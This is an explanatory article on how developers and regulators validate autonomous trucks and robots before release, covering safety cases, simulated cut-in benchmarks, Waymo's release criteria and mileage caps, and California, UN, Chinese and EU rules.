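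Developers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by fixing the fault and testing again, or by keeping the system out of that scenario. Finding unknown ones takes varied driving, in shadow mode or under supervision, and people who try to imagine what could go wrong. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that companies explain how their tests cover both known and unknown unsafe scenarios.

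Engineers cannot count the unknown scenarios, but they can track how often new ones turn up, much as Good's formula does for new kinds of hazard. One possible measure, given by Favarò and colleagues, is the rate at which Waymo discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. But after a year of driving on dry roads, the truck's rate could be close to zero by autumn, just before the first frost exposes it to new scenarios.

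### One claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In 2020 the American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists topics that a safety case should address and calls for an independent assessment, but does not set a pass mark or a required number of test miles.

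For example, the haulage company might claim that, within its ODD, the truck avoids vehicles that cut in at least as well as an attentive human driver. Favarò and colleagues describe a comparison of this kind at Waymo. Engineers put the software through conflicts that other road users cause and compare it with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. They count the cases where the software does better or worse, considering both collisions and likely injuries. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.

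Suppose the truck goes through 1,000 simulated cut-ins. It does better than the model driver in 60, worse in 20 and equally well in the rest, so its overall score is higher. A reviewer should still look at the 20 cases where it did worse. If they all involve motorcycles, the truck has a specific fault that the overall score doesn't show.

The simulated results support the claim only if the simulated truck brakes like the real one. The company could show this with closed-course stops at several speeds and loads. It could use shadow-mode recordings to check that the 1,000 cut-ins resemble those on its route. It also needs evidence that the truck will stay within its ODD, such as tests of the temperature limit. If a driver then finds ice on the route at 6 °C, that part of the argument fails, and the company can no longer rely on the claim at that temperature, even though the simulated results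 haven't changed.

Claims about injury rates are harder to support before release. In an example about a system that drives in traffic jams, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) assumes that human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 300 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system does no worse. A safety case for a new system therefore has to rely on simulation and less serious events.

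### Deciding on a release

Waymo uses twelve criteria, which include cybersecurity, traffic rules, unnecessary stops, and behavior near pedestrians and cyclists. Some concern how well the vehicle drives, and others whether staff have finished a process, such as analysing each known hazard. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number, so people have to weigh the results together. The staff in charge of each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. Other staff write the safety case, so that people are less likely to look only for evidence that their own methods work.

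Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are. Other companies may set different thresholds, since Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to determine readiness. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that they rely partly on engineering experience and that time and budget also affect how much they test.

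The Safety Board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions, install the release on part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. A cap limits the harm from undiscovered faults. If the truck's accident rate could be as high as 3.6 per million miles, a cap of 10,000 miles keeps the expected number of accidents below 0.04.

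A small rollout is also less likely to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a new version does something dangerous once per 100,000 miles. If a company installs it on 5 of its 100 trucks, and each drives 8,300 miles in the first month, the fault has about a one in three chance of appearing that month. With all 100 trucks, it would appear about eight times. The first known case of Waymo's school-bus fault occurred after Waymo had installed the release widely.

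### What the rules require

California requires road trials before commercial service. On April 28, 2026, the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that companies could apply to test and deploy heavy driverless trucks in the state for the first time. A company must drive these trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then 500,000 miles without one, and it can drive up to 400,000 miles of either phase outside California. For lighter vehicles, each phase is 50,000 miles.

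The miles with a safety driver must cover all the conditions in which the truck is meant to operate, but the rule sets no minimum mileage for each condition. If the haulage company excluded ice at first and wanted to add it later, it would need an updated safety case and at least 250,000 test miles across the new ODD.

The mileage rule is a poor test for rare faults. If the software stayed the same throughout, a million test miles would almost certainly reveal a fault that appears once every 100,000 miles on average, but would probably miss a hazard that occurs once in 10 million.

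California relies on the safety case for the rest. The DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so it asks each company to explain which standards and methods it used. It can also restrict a fleet's size, its speed, and the locations and weather in which it operates. In November 2026, it barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways.

In June, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to test their systems virtually, on a track and on real roads, and to have a safety management system, a safety case and a way to monitor vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a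 single performance threshold.

The forum adopted the rules in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185, which covers trucks, is for countries that have agreed to recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The other form is a global technical regulation, which each country has to write into its own law before it applies there. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the United States, Canada and China voted on this one because they don't belong to the agreement on recognising approvals.

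China has already published a mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new types of automated vehicle, including trucks, from July 2027.

Rules for other robots depend more on what the learned software does. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess machinery that relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" for a safety function. If a fence and a conventional emergency stop protect workers from a robot arm, the learned policy probably does not count as a safety function, but the manufacturer still has to assess the risks of the whole machine.

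### Hazards that are dangerous to try

The case for compulsory live trials is that the earlier stages can share the same wrong assumption. If engineers build both a world model and a simulator from the truck's dry-road log, both may underestimate its stopping distance on ice. The engineers could mistake that agreement for confirmation, but one stop on an iced track would reveal the error.

Live trials can also kill people. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel had been looking at a phone. Herzberg, unlike the driver, had never agreed to take part in a test. Testers cannot stage some hazards realistically without endangering someone, and a robot sent into a damaged reactor may get only one attempt.

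These objections apply most to tests on public roads and least to tests on closed courses. Engineers can use foam targets, dummies and low speeds there to try many dangerous situations with the policy in control. The reactor robot can practise in a full-size copy of the building, with an operator or a shield ready to stop it.

If even that is impossible, the company should have to restrict the machine more, for instance with a narrower ODD or a lower mileage cap. Waiving the trial without such a restriction would give the machine the most freedom where a mistake does the most harm. The haulage company can test its emergency stop on an iced track, so it should do that before letting the policy drive in winter.
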